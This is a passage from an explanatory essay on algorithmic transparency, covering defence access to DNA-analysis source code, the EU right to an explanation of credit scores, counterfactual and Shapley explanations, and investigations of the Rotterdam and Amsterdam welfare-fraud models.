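Defence experts reply that a test covers only the conditions someone thought to try. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, computer scientists who filed a brief in *Pickett*, pointed out that a small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its output, so a right answer on one sample does not guarantee a right answer on a similar one. In FST, for example, a locus whose alleles added up to 96.9% counted in full, but one at 97% did not count at all.

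Validation tests may also miss errors in samples from relatives, since most of these programs assume that the contributors are unrelated. In 2025 a federal court in New York excluded DNA evidence in a case where six biological relatives had used the same comforter. According to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, the court also cited gaps in the laboratory's capability and facts that prosecutors had failed to give it. Testing the software on mixtures from relatives would address the gap in validation. Reading the code would show that the program assumes unrelated contributors, but not how much that assumption distorts the result.

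Tests are worst at showing whether a program follows its published description. FST gave sensible answers on most samples but did not work the way sworn testimony had described. Someone who saw only its outputs could notice a discrepancy, as the defence lawyers with the home-made version did, but could not trace it to the 97% rule.

The argument for testing also depends on outsiders being able to see the tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published a draft of its review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, in 2021 and the final version in December 2024, after receiving 63 sets of comments. Bove notes that the final version omits the draft's concern about a lack of "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA. It still warns that too little data is public for outsiders to assess the programs independently. The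 court answered that anonymous scientists had peer-reviewed eight of TrueAllele's 42 studies. This does not fully address the concern, since reviewers of a paper do not usually rerun the program. The office never published its validation data for FST. In 2012, after litigation, it gave defence lawyers a printed copy, which they had to scan and partly retype.

In the murder case *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux (2025) admitted STRmix after twelve days of testimony and argument. The judge remarked that the defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential, but that none of them had completed one for the hearing.

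### Reading code under supervision

A defence expert who gets access to source code may still be unable to do much with it. Cybergenetics first offered Pickett's expert a visit at a time and place the company chose, supervised in person and recorded on video. He could read the code on a computer that accepted no storage devices and take handwritten notes, which he would have to hand over. A breach would make him automatically liable for $1,000,000. The company later dropped the demand for the notes, but prosecutors still wanted the automatic penalty, even for negligence, and $3,000,000 in liability insurance.

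Adams, who was also Pickett's expert, objected to being unable to compile or run the code. In the FST review, a reader with a pen could have found the 97% rule, which takes up a few lines. But to learn that the rule affected 104 mixtures, and in which direction, reviewers needed a working copy of the program, a second copy with the function disabled, and scripts to run both repeatedly. Adams also objected to the ban on email, because he would need to ask biologists and statisticians whether an odd-looking line was a mistake or a reasonable choice.

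Cybergenetics had a real interest in protecting its code, because at least ten groups were making similar software. Pickett's lawyers proposed to keep out anyone with a stake in a competing product, seal all court filings, and punish wilful violations, while letting the expert use software tools and take screenshots of relevant lines. The appeals court called these protections reasonable. It noted that in patent cases, where the secrets are often worth far more, a model order used in northern California lets reviewers print parts of the code and sets no automatic fine.

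Courts still differ on whether and how defence experts may examine source code. In *Commonwealth of Virginia vs. Clark Watson* (2020), the Circuit Court of Fairfax County let defence experts read TrueAllele's code on an iPad in the office of the lawyer for its maker, Cybergenetics. They could take notes but not make copies, and needed the company's written permission to take a photograph. *TrueAllele® Transparency* now lists code access for opposing experts among Cybergenetics' standard disclosures, but the company's list of rulings includes a Georgia court's February 2026 refusal to grant access.

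Protective orders also limit what a reviewer can tell anyone else. Defence experts examined TrueAllele's code in *Ellis*, though one wanted more access than he got, and the case ended in a guilty plea. Anderson's lawyers later hired that expert. He testified about average error rates in software but named no specific fault in TrueAllele, and the appeals court counted this against the request for the code. The lawyers could not present anything he had found in *Ellis* without first seeking relief from the protective order in that case, which they did not do.

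## Explaining a credit score without disclosing the algorithm

The defendants in the DNA cases wanted source code so that an expert could examine it. Someone turned down by a phone company is unlikely to hire an expert, and European Union law gives her a right to an explanation instead. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In most such cases, people may also give their point of view, contest the decision, and ask for a human to intervene.

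Lawyers disagreed for years about how much the phrase required. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and proposed a kind of explanation that lenders could give anyway. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that people had "a genuine right to an explanation", separate from the one in the AI Act. The court also suggested that an explanation very like the one proposed in 2017 might satisfy this right.

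### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a mobile operator that refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she was not creditworthy enough. The operator made the final decision, but the CJEU had ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

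CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain its logic. D&B had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had not told her enough to understand how it had arrived at the score. D&B told her nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done its duty. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

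The explanation was also probably wrong. The information D&B gave CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the operator had refused her because it considered her too unreliable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B had described something other than the assessment behind the refusal.

That court appointed an expert to determine what information D&B had to give her. The expert said D&B should disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, D&B should also supply a list of other people's scores under the same rule from the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024) reports in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an opinion advising the CJEU on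 the case, that the expert required at least 25 comparable cases.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much a company must disclose for the information to be "meaningful", whether the person must be able to check it, and what happens when the company claims a trade secret.

### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for them. It therefore held that CK could require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company cannot refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complex to explain.

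The word "actually" matters most for CK. "Equal weighting" is concise and intelligible, but it doesn't help CK if D&B calculated the score behind the refusal differently. The CJEU said that if equal weighting gave a different result from the real score, D&B would have to explain the procedure that led to the real score.

The CJEU also held that a company does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. This holding does not settle whether a company must ever disclose the formula. On that question, the CJEU cited official guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. Richard de la Tour had gone further and advised that companies never owe customers the details of their algorithms, although they may volunteer them along with an explanation.

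The CJEU's objection to formulas makes sense for a model with hundreds of factors, but the formula is the clearest explanation of a rule like "income minus 5 for each missed payment". Someone who can't read a complex formula could take it to an organisation that can, such as Civio, which wanted to examine BOSCO's code.

The CJEU said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU did not use that term. It might not be enough on its own, because a counterfactual mentions only the data that would have to change, and CK is entitled to know which data D&B used.

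### Who weighs the trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information when access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance. Trade secrets may limit what a person sees, but they cannot justify telling her nothing. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case and decides how much to pass on.

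D&B might therefore have to show a judge its formula while CK received only an explanation in words. The judge could compare the two, but the Vienna court had already pointed out the drawback that CK could not do so herself. In the DNA cases, by contrast, protective orders let the defence's own expert read the code.

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies. It expected a high standard. A general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and an answer had to address the individual's own case. Agencies that relied on trade secrets would have to submit the material, and any agency that broke the rules could be fined.

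One agency soon lost its case because it did not follow this procedure. According to *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a report by the marketing news site PPC Land, the Federal Administrative Court rejected the agency's claim of secrecy in May 2025. The court had repeatedly asked the agency to identify and submit the information it claimed was secret, but the agency had not done so.

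### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the values of some variables and the other values that would have changed the model's score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it describes the smallest change that would have been enough to change the score.

To find that change, the lender keeps the model as it is and searches for altered data, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

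λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term grows as the model's output gets further from the one she wants, and the second grows as the altered data get further from her real data. The lender raises λ, which gives the first term more weight, and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. If a model only returns yes or no, the lender can look for the application closest to hers that the model would approve.

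The result depends heavily on d, the measure of distance. There is no natural exchange rate between €1,000 of income and one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much people typically differ, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |x − x′| / MAD

To find the MAD of income, the lender takes the median income, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. For incomes of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40, the median is 20, the gaps are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 20, and the MAD is 5. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features, which makes them easier to understand.

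They showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. They searched for what would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. When they measured distance by adding up squared changes, without adjusting for scale, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 (American grades usually stop at about 4) and an exam score of 20.6. Grades run over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them counted as small. With the MAD distance, the search for the same student and network left her grades alone and returned an exam score of 34.9.

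### Two lenders with the same explanation

Suppose an applicant has an annual income of €20,000 and two missed payments. One lender uses Rule A, which grants credit if annual income minus €5,000 per missed payment is at least €15,000. Another uses Rule B, which grants credit if the applicant has at most one missed payment or an annual income of at least €25,000.

Her score under Rule A is 20 − 10 = 10, which is too low. She also fails Rule B because she meets neither of its conditions. With only one missed payment, she would score 15 under Rule A and meet the first condition of Rule B. With an income of 25, she would also score 15 under Rule A and meet the second condition of Rule B. Both lenders can therefore truthfully tell her that she would have got the credit with only one missed payment or with an income of 25.

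| Income | Missed payments | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| 20 | 1 | grant | grant |
| 25 | 2 | grant | grant |
| 10 | 1 | refuse | grant |
| 25 | 3 | refuse | grant |

The lender using Rule A refuses credit to someone with an income of 10 and one missed payment, because 10 − 5 = 5 is too low. The lender using Rule B grants it, because one missed payment is acceptable at any income. The first applicant could not have predicted these decisions from her explanation, because it gives her two ways of getting approved but doesn't tell her whether the lender weighs income against missed payments or sets a separate limit for each.

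Her explanation also may not hold later, because it was based on everything else staying the same. If her income rises to 25 but she misses another payment in the meantime, the lender with Rule A will refuse her again, but the lender with Rule B will not.

The lender has told her little about its rule, but she could learn more by comparing her answer with another customer's. Suppose another customer has an income of 20 and three missed payments, and asks what income would have been enough. Under Rule A the answer is 30, and under Rule B it is 25. If the two customers find that one more missed payment raised the required income from 25 to 30, they can rule out Rule B. If they also know that the lender uses a weighted sum, they can work out Rule A exactly. Counterfactuals therefore don't protect a simple rule well once enough customers share them, though a model with hundreds of factors would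 be much harder to reconstruct.

### Choosing which explanation to give

Most refusals have more than one counterfactual, and the lender normally chooses which to report. With a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 5 for income and 1 for missed payments, the applicant's two counterfactuals are equally close, since 5/5 and 1/1 are both 1. If the lender's other customers had more varied incomes, with a MAD of 10, "income 25" would be closer, at a distance of 0.5, and she would get different advice because of what other people earn. If more than half of the customers had never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments would be zero, and the lender would need another measure to avoid dividing by zero.

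Wachter and colleagues accept that there can be many counterfactuals, and say a lender should often give several different ones instead of searching for a single ideal one. They also think the choice should take account of what the applicant can change, since she can do something about a missed payment but not about her age. This advice is for a lender that wants to help, but one that would rather not discuss missed payments could still report only the income without saying anything false.

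The law-school network shows that a selection of explanations can hide a model's bias. The explanations for the two black students included a change of race to white, which exposed the bias. Those for the three white students mentioned only exam scores, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race didn't matter. They think statistical analysis of many decisions is generally a better way to find bias than explanations of individual decisions.

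The CJEU's requirements limit this freedom somewhat, because a company that has to make clear which personal data it used cannot leave out the missed payments altogether. But a list of inputs would not show how much each one counted, and the CJEU did not say who should choose the counterfactual.

### Checking whether the explanation is true

An applicant cannot tell a false counterfactual from a true one by reading it. She could test it by applying again after her income reaches 25. If the lender refuses her, either the explanation was false or something else has changed, perhaps the model. But if the lender had told her 30 when 25 was enough, she would not find out, because an income of 30 would work too.

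Credit agencies have given people information that conflicted with other evidence. D&B's account of CK's credit standing was inconsistent with the refusal. In the Austrian case from May 2025, according to PPC Land, the agency had claimed to hold no specific scoring data about the person, but the court proceedings revealed that it had sent out scores for them in 2016 and 2018.

In Richard de la Tour's view, the information had to be complete enough for the person to verify it and to see an objective link between the method and the result. The CJEU's answer does not repeat this requirement. It mentions a person's separate right to see her own data and check it for mistakes, but even if the data is correct, that does not show that the company used it as it says. To check this, she mostly has to rely on the authority or a court, which can demand the formula and run her data through it.

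The expert's list of comparable cases would have given CK a way to check the company's explanation herself. If the applicant in the example could see the results of 25 other customers, she might find one with a low income and one missed payment, and learn whether the lender's rule was more like A or B. But those customers have privacy rights too. Richard de la Tour thought that anonymous examples could help a person understand a decision. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that objects to releasing other people's data has to submit the data to the authority or court. The comparable cases would be the most useful item on the expert's list for exposing a false explanation, unless the company chose the cases itself.

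### How courts have applied the judgment

A German regional court turned the CJEU's suggestion into a detailed order in April 2025. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to one bank after another for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused her. For each of 19 enquiries, the court ordered the credit agency to tell her the score it had reported, the data it had used, and what the score would have been without each item of data. It also awarded her €3,000, mainly because not knowing which data counted against her had made her feel powerless.

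If removing similar items one at a time doesn't change the score, the agency must remove them together. Suppose anyone who has missed at least one payment loses 50 points. If a customer has missed two, removing only one would not change her score, and she might conclude that the missed payments did not matter. Removing both would raise her score by 50 points.

This method is closer to feature attribution than to a counterfactual, and it reveals more. If a lender used the left side of Rule A as a score, the applicant would score 10 with her missed payments and 20 without them, so she would learn that they lowered her score by 10 points. The court doubted that anyone could rebuild the agency's system from such answers. It added that the agency's market position probably depended less on its program than on the many businesses that regularly send it data. The second argument is stronger, because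 a few such answers would reveal the weights of a simple formula. The agency also keeps some discretion, because when it removes an applicant's income from a model that requires one, it must choose a substitute value.

In late 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled in the dispute that had led to the CJEU's 2023 decision on SCHUFA. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the applicant had asked for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank regarded as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no negative records of the applicant's payments. The court held that SCHUFA had to rank the factors by their influence on the score and explain how changes in the data would alter it, but did not have to reveal its formulas. Abstract or general information was not enough, according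 to a summary of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce.

In April 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score that customers could calculate themselves from twelve published criteria, replacing a system with more than 250 possible factors. The Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason why SCHUFA, having promised this, could not explain an old score.

Other claimants have lost before any judge considered the quality of the explanation, because they could not show that a score had led to a decision about them. The Bayreuth court presumed that banks which pay for a score rely on it, and left the agency to prove otherwise. In January 2026, a higher court took a stricter view in OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). The claimant only vaguely suspected that he or she had lost a tenancy because of a score.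 The judges said they intended to dismiss the appeal, and that the agency did not have to account for other people's decisions. They added that the right to information does not extend to every processing step and algorithm, which is compatible with the CJEU's judgment. LG München II (2025) had also held that an agency does not have to explain its scoring if there was no automated decision.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), agreed in June 2026 that an agency does not have to explain a score merely because it could lead to an automatic decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court had ordered the agency to explain the logic behind it because such scores could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order because the lower court had not established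 that anyone had made such a decision about him.

This condition is hard on people who are refused without being given reasons. They have to show that the score mattered before they can get an explanation of it, and often only the bank or the landlord knows whether it did. A 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues would avoid this problem by having lenders give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where a human also took part.

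## Two welfare-fraud models opened to outside investigators

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. An investigation could mean handing over bank statements, or a home visit in which officials reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Recipients could not tell whether the model had singled them out. The city suspended the model after government-backed auditors criticised this secrecy and warned that some of the data could bias the results, according to a story published by the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism.

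In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and published what they found by running it. Lighthouse and other partners later examined Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam had designed to be easy to read.

### Obtaining Rotterdam's model piece by piece

The reporters sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam released its code. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city's first response contained the code for training the model, a list of inputs with a figure for the importance of each, evaluations of the model's performance, and a handbook for data scientists.

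The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and about 20 measures of language. Another 54 were caseworkers' subjective judgements, according to WIRED's article *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which the Pulitzer Center republished. From this list alone, people can dispute whether a city should use such information at all. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. Age had the highest importance figure, nearly three times that of the next input, but such figures do not show whether being young raises or lowers a score.

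The evaluations showed a weak model. According to the city, it was 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules in about 21% of recipients, so if the city was counting breaches found, about 32 in every 100 investigations prompted by the model would find one. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given these figures, but investigations of the other 68 people would have found no breach.

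The code included a test for whether the model flagged people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status more often than others. The city said it had never run this test, although it had run similar ones and found that some groups were over-represented. Lighthouse had the code and documents but no training data, so it could carry out only a partial audit, as it explained in *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

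After a year of negotiations, and facing a possible court case, the city also handed over the file containing the trained model. The reporters could then calculate scores for made-up people. To see how the model treated realistic people, they needed the training data, which the city refused to release on privacy grounds. It instead sent a web page with charts of each input, and the reporters found that the page also contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data. They kept it for the analysis and decided to delete it after publication.

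The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated before. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. The city had therefore trained the model with very little evidence about young people, even though age was the model's most important input. The record of which of these people had broken the rules was still missing.

Outside investigators rarely get such access. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, describes a Michigan lawyer who represented people accused by the state's unemployment-fraud system. Ten years after the system's launch, he still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

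### Why the code does not contain the score

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about a person, and each answer determines the next question. Each route through the tree ends in a number.

The training program builds the trees one after another. Suppose half the people in the training data broke the rules, so the starting estimate for everyone is 0.5. The first tree might add 0.1 for people under 30 and subtract 0.1 for everyone else. If under-30s who passed a Dutch exam broke the rules less than 60% of the time, the estimate for them is now too high, and the second tree can lower it a little. Each tree corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. Rotterdam's model has 500 trees with up to nine questions each. To score someone, the computer adds up the numbers from all 500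 trees and scales the total to a number between 0 and 1.

The page *rotterdam risk scores*, by a developer who built a public interface for the model, follows an invented recipient through one of the real trees. She had her first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at her address for less than 4,550 days, and has fewer than 4.5 appointment write-ups "with unique results". After a few more questions, the tree gives her a value of 0.0066, which means almost nothing until the computer adds the values from the other 499 trees.

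As with other learned models, these questions, cut-off points and numbers are in the model file, not the training code. The city retrained the model every year, so a person's score could change from one year to the next even if the code stayed nearly the same. Someone with the code and the complete training data could have built a close copy of the model, but the reporters did not know who had broken the rules, so they needed the model file.

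The file gives every score exactly, but nobody could learn much by reading up to 4,500 questions. The public interface can print an invented person's route through the trees as text, and one such route is a single sentence with well over a hundred conditions, ending in a score of 0.6661. The reporters relied on experiments instead.

### Changing one characteristic at a time

The reporters compared groups in two ways. First, they scored the real people in the training data and compared groups such as men and women. A gap between men and women could be due to gender or to something that tends to go with it. The reporters therefore made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, changing nothing else, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if that person's score was above the cut-off for the top 10% of the original data.

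In the real data, parents' share of the flagged group was almost 1.7 times their share of the whole. When the reporters changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the figure was 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics of parents, such as their relationships. For gender, other characteristics had hidden part of the effect. Real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men on average, but changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02, and the model flagged the female copies 1.25 times as often as the male ones.

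Language and age mattered more. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when the reporters set everyone's Dutch level to poor as when they set it to good. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest.

Some inputs can't sensibly be changed alone. For example, someone with two children must also be a parent. The reporters found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and the data, and changed the linked inputs together. Some of the altered records still described implausible people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

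These experiments are good evidence of how the model used gender and language. They cannot show whether it was wrong about women more often than about men, because that requires knowing who broke the rules. The city could have replied that the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, but it accepted that the model was biased and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination in any case.

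### Dividing a score with Shapley values

WIRED's article also changed several characteristics of a profile, one after another. It started with a typical Rotterdam-born man of 30, in place 16,815 on a list of 30,000 where everyone above 27,000 risked an investigation. Changing the profile's sex to female moved it up 4,542 places. Adding two children moved it up another 2,134, the recent end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The resulting profile, "Sara", was in place 28,717. The places are approximate because the reporters simulated the list from an average and a spread that the city gave them.

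The figure of 4,542 is the effect of gender on someone with no children and no money troubles, so it isn't the part of Sara's position that is due to her gender. If the reporters had changed gender last, they would probably have got a different number, because the trees can lead men and women to different questions.

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 game theory paper, deal with this by averaging over every possible order. Suppose a model outputs 10 for someone with neither factor A nor factor B, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone, and 60 with both.

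| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A's share is 30 and B's is 20. Together with the starting value of 10, they add up to 60. The same method works for any number of factors, but 315 inputs can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so software has to sample the orders or use shortcuts.

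The shares do not show what would happen if one factor changed. Without B, this person's score would fall from 60 to 30, a drop of 30, although B's share is only 20. They also do not show how the factors interact. A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, but together they add 50, and the Shapley calculation splits the extra 20 equally between them. A second model that outputs 10, 40, 30 and 60 in the same four situations would give the same shares of 30 and 20, even though its factors do not interact. Someone with A alone would score 30 on the first model and 40 on the second.

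The analyst also has to choose the starting point. A 28-year-old's age might account for a large share of her score if she is compared with the average recipient, but for none of it if she is compared with another 28-year-old. Everyone has an age, so the analyst must decide what "without age" means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes two common answers. One fills in ages from other people regardless of the person's other characteristics, which can create impossible people like the parents in Rotterdam's altered data. The other uses ages only from people who are otherwise similar to her. The two approaches give the same result only if the inputs are unrelated, which is never true of welfare data.

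### Attributions that disagree or mislead

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. According to Sarpong and Commey, the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

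Disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong, since the two may measure different things, but users still need a way to choose between them. In a second study, with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed people either relying on arbitrary habits, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. A company with no better way to choose could easily pick the attribution it liked best.

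Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that dishonest model owners can manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. These tools test a model on altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person. An owner can therefore write a model that detects these unrealistic cases and scores them by a harmless rule, while scoring real people by a discriminatory one. An investigator with the model's code might discover this, but a customer who saw only the attributions would not.

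### Amsterdam's readable model

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents of Smart Check in January 2023, the city complied at once. The city was still developing the model, which would pick out new welfare applications for investigators to check. Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model with 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or age. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

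Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine. Training builds it from many small trees, as in Rotterdam, but each tree may ask about only one input. The computer can then merge all the trees about, say, the number of addresses into one table, which gives the points for one address, two addresses and so on. In its basic form, the model is the sum

total = starting value + points for input 1 + points for input 2 + … + points for input 15,

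which the computer then converts to a score between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, the starting value is −0.3, and an applicant gets 0.4 for having three addresses on file, 0.2 for having received benefits before, and 0.1 for her assets. Her total is 0.4. The usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns this into a score of 0.60, so she goes to an investigator. If having only one address adds −0.2 instead, her total would have been −0.2 and her score 0.45, and she would have avoided the check. She can work this out from the tables, without experiments or attribution software. Three addresses add 0.4 to every applicant's total, whatever their assets.

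This simplicity limits what the model can represent. A basic model of this type could not produce the outputs 10, 30, 20 and 60 from the Shapley example, because if A adds 20 to the starting 10 and B adds 10, both together must give 40. Engineers can add a separate table for a pair of inputs, which would show the extra 20. But adding tables for hundreds of pairs would make the model hard to read.

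### What the Amsterdam pilot found

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article that the Pulitzer Center republished. It then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff checked the results without consequences for the applicants. The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but which group it disadvantaged depended on the measure.

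| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To close the gap, it retrained the model with different weights on the past cases. Among people whose applications had deserved an investigation, those with non-Western nationalities now counted for less and those with Western nationalities for more. The reverse applied to the rest. The reweighting almost removed the gap on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap on the third and made the model more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents.

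In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. It had hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

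Lighthouse says the model flagged too many people partly because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias, which the city found by checking what happened to real applicants. It could not have found the bias from the tables of points, because they contain neither gender nor nationality.

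Data protection law prevented the city from giving reporters these applicants' records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. This protected privacy better than Rotterdam's accident did, but the reporters had to trust the city's numbers. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the differences did not change the conclusions.

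In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The project manager had wanted another year to improve it. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultant. Applications went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that by returning to caseworkers the city was also choosing a biased process.

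### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should build models people can understand, as Amsterdam did, rather than explain incomprehensible ones afterwards. Contrary to common belief, she writes, simple methods are usually about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. In her work on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to understand the results helped more, because it led her team to errors in the data.

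Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A computer search for the best short list of rules, using data from one Florida county, produced just three. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods do no better at this task.

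She also objects that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but the real calculation may not have used race. Her argument applies to explanations that replace a model with a simpler copy, but not to the Rotterdam experiments, which used the real model, or to exact Shapley values, which are correct but leave out a great deal.

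Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable alternative was. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) goes slightly further by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the black box, and predicts that this would make such models rare in high-stakes decisions.

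Krishna and colleagues make the usual reply that complex models, such as deep neural networks, are often more accurate. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have greatly improved image recognition, though she thinks engineers can make even those models partly interpretable. She also admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a model that customers could copy onto an index card.

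A different reply is that readable models may help their readers less than expected. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. If that holds for caseworkers, a city would need to test how they use the tables of points as well as publish them.

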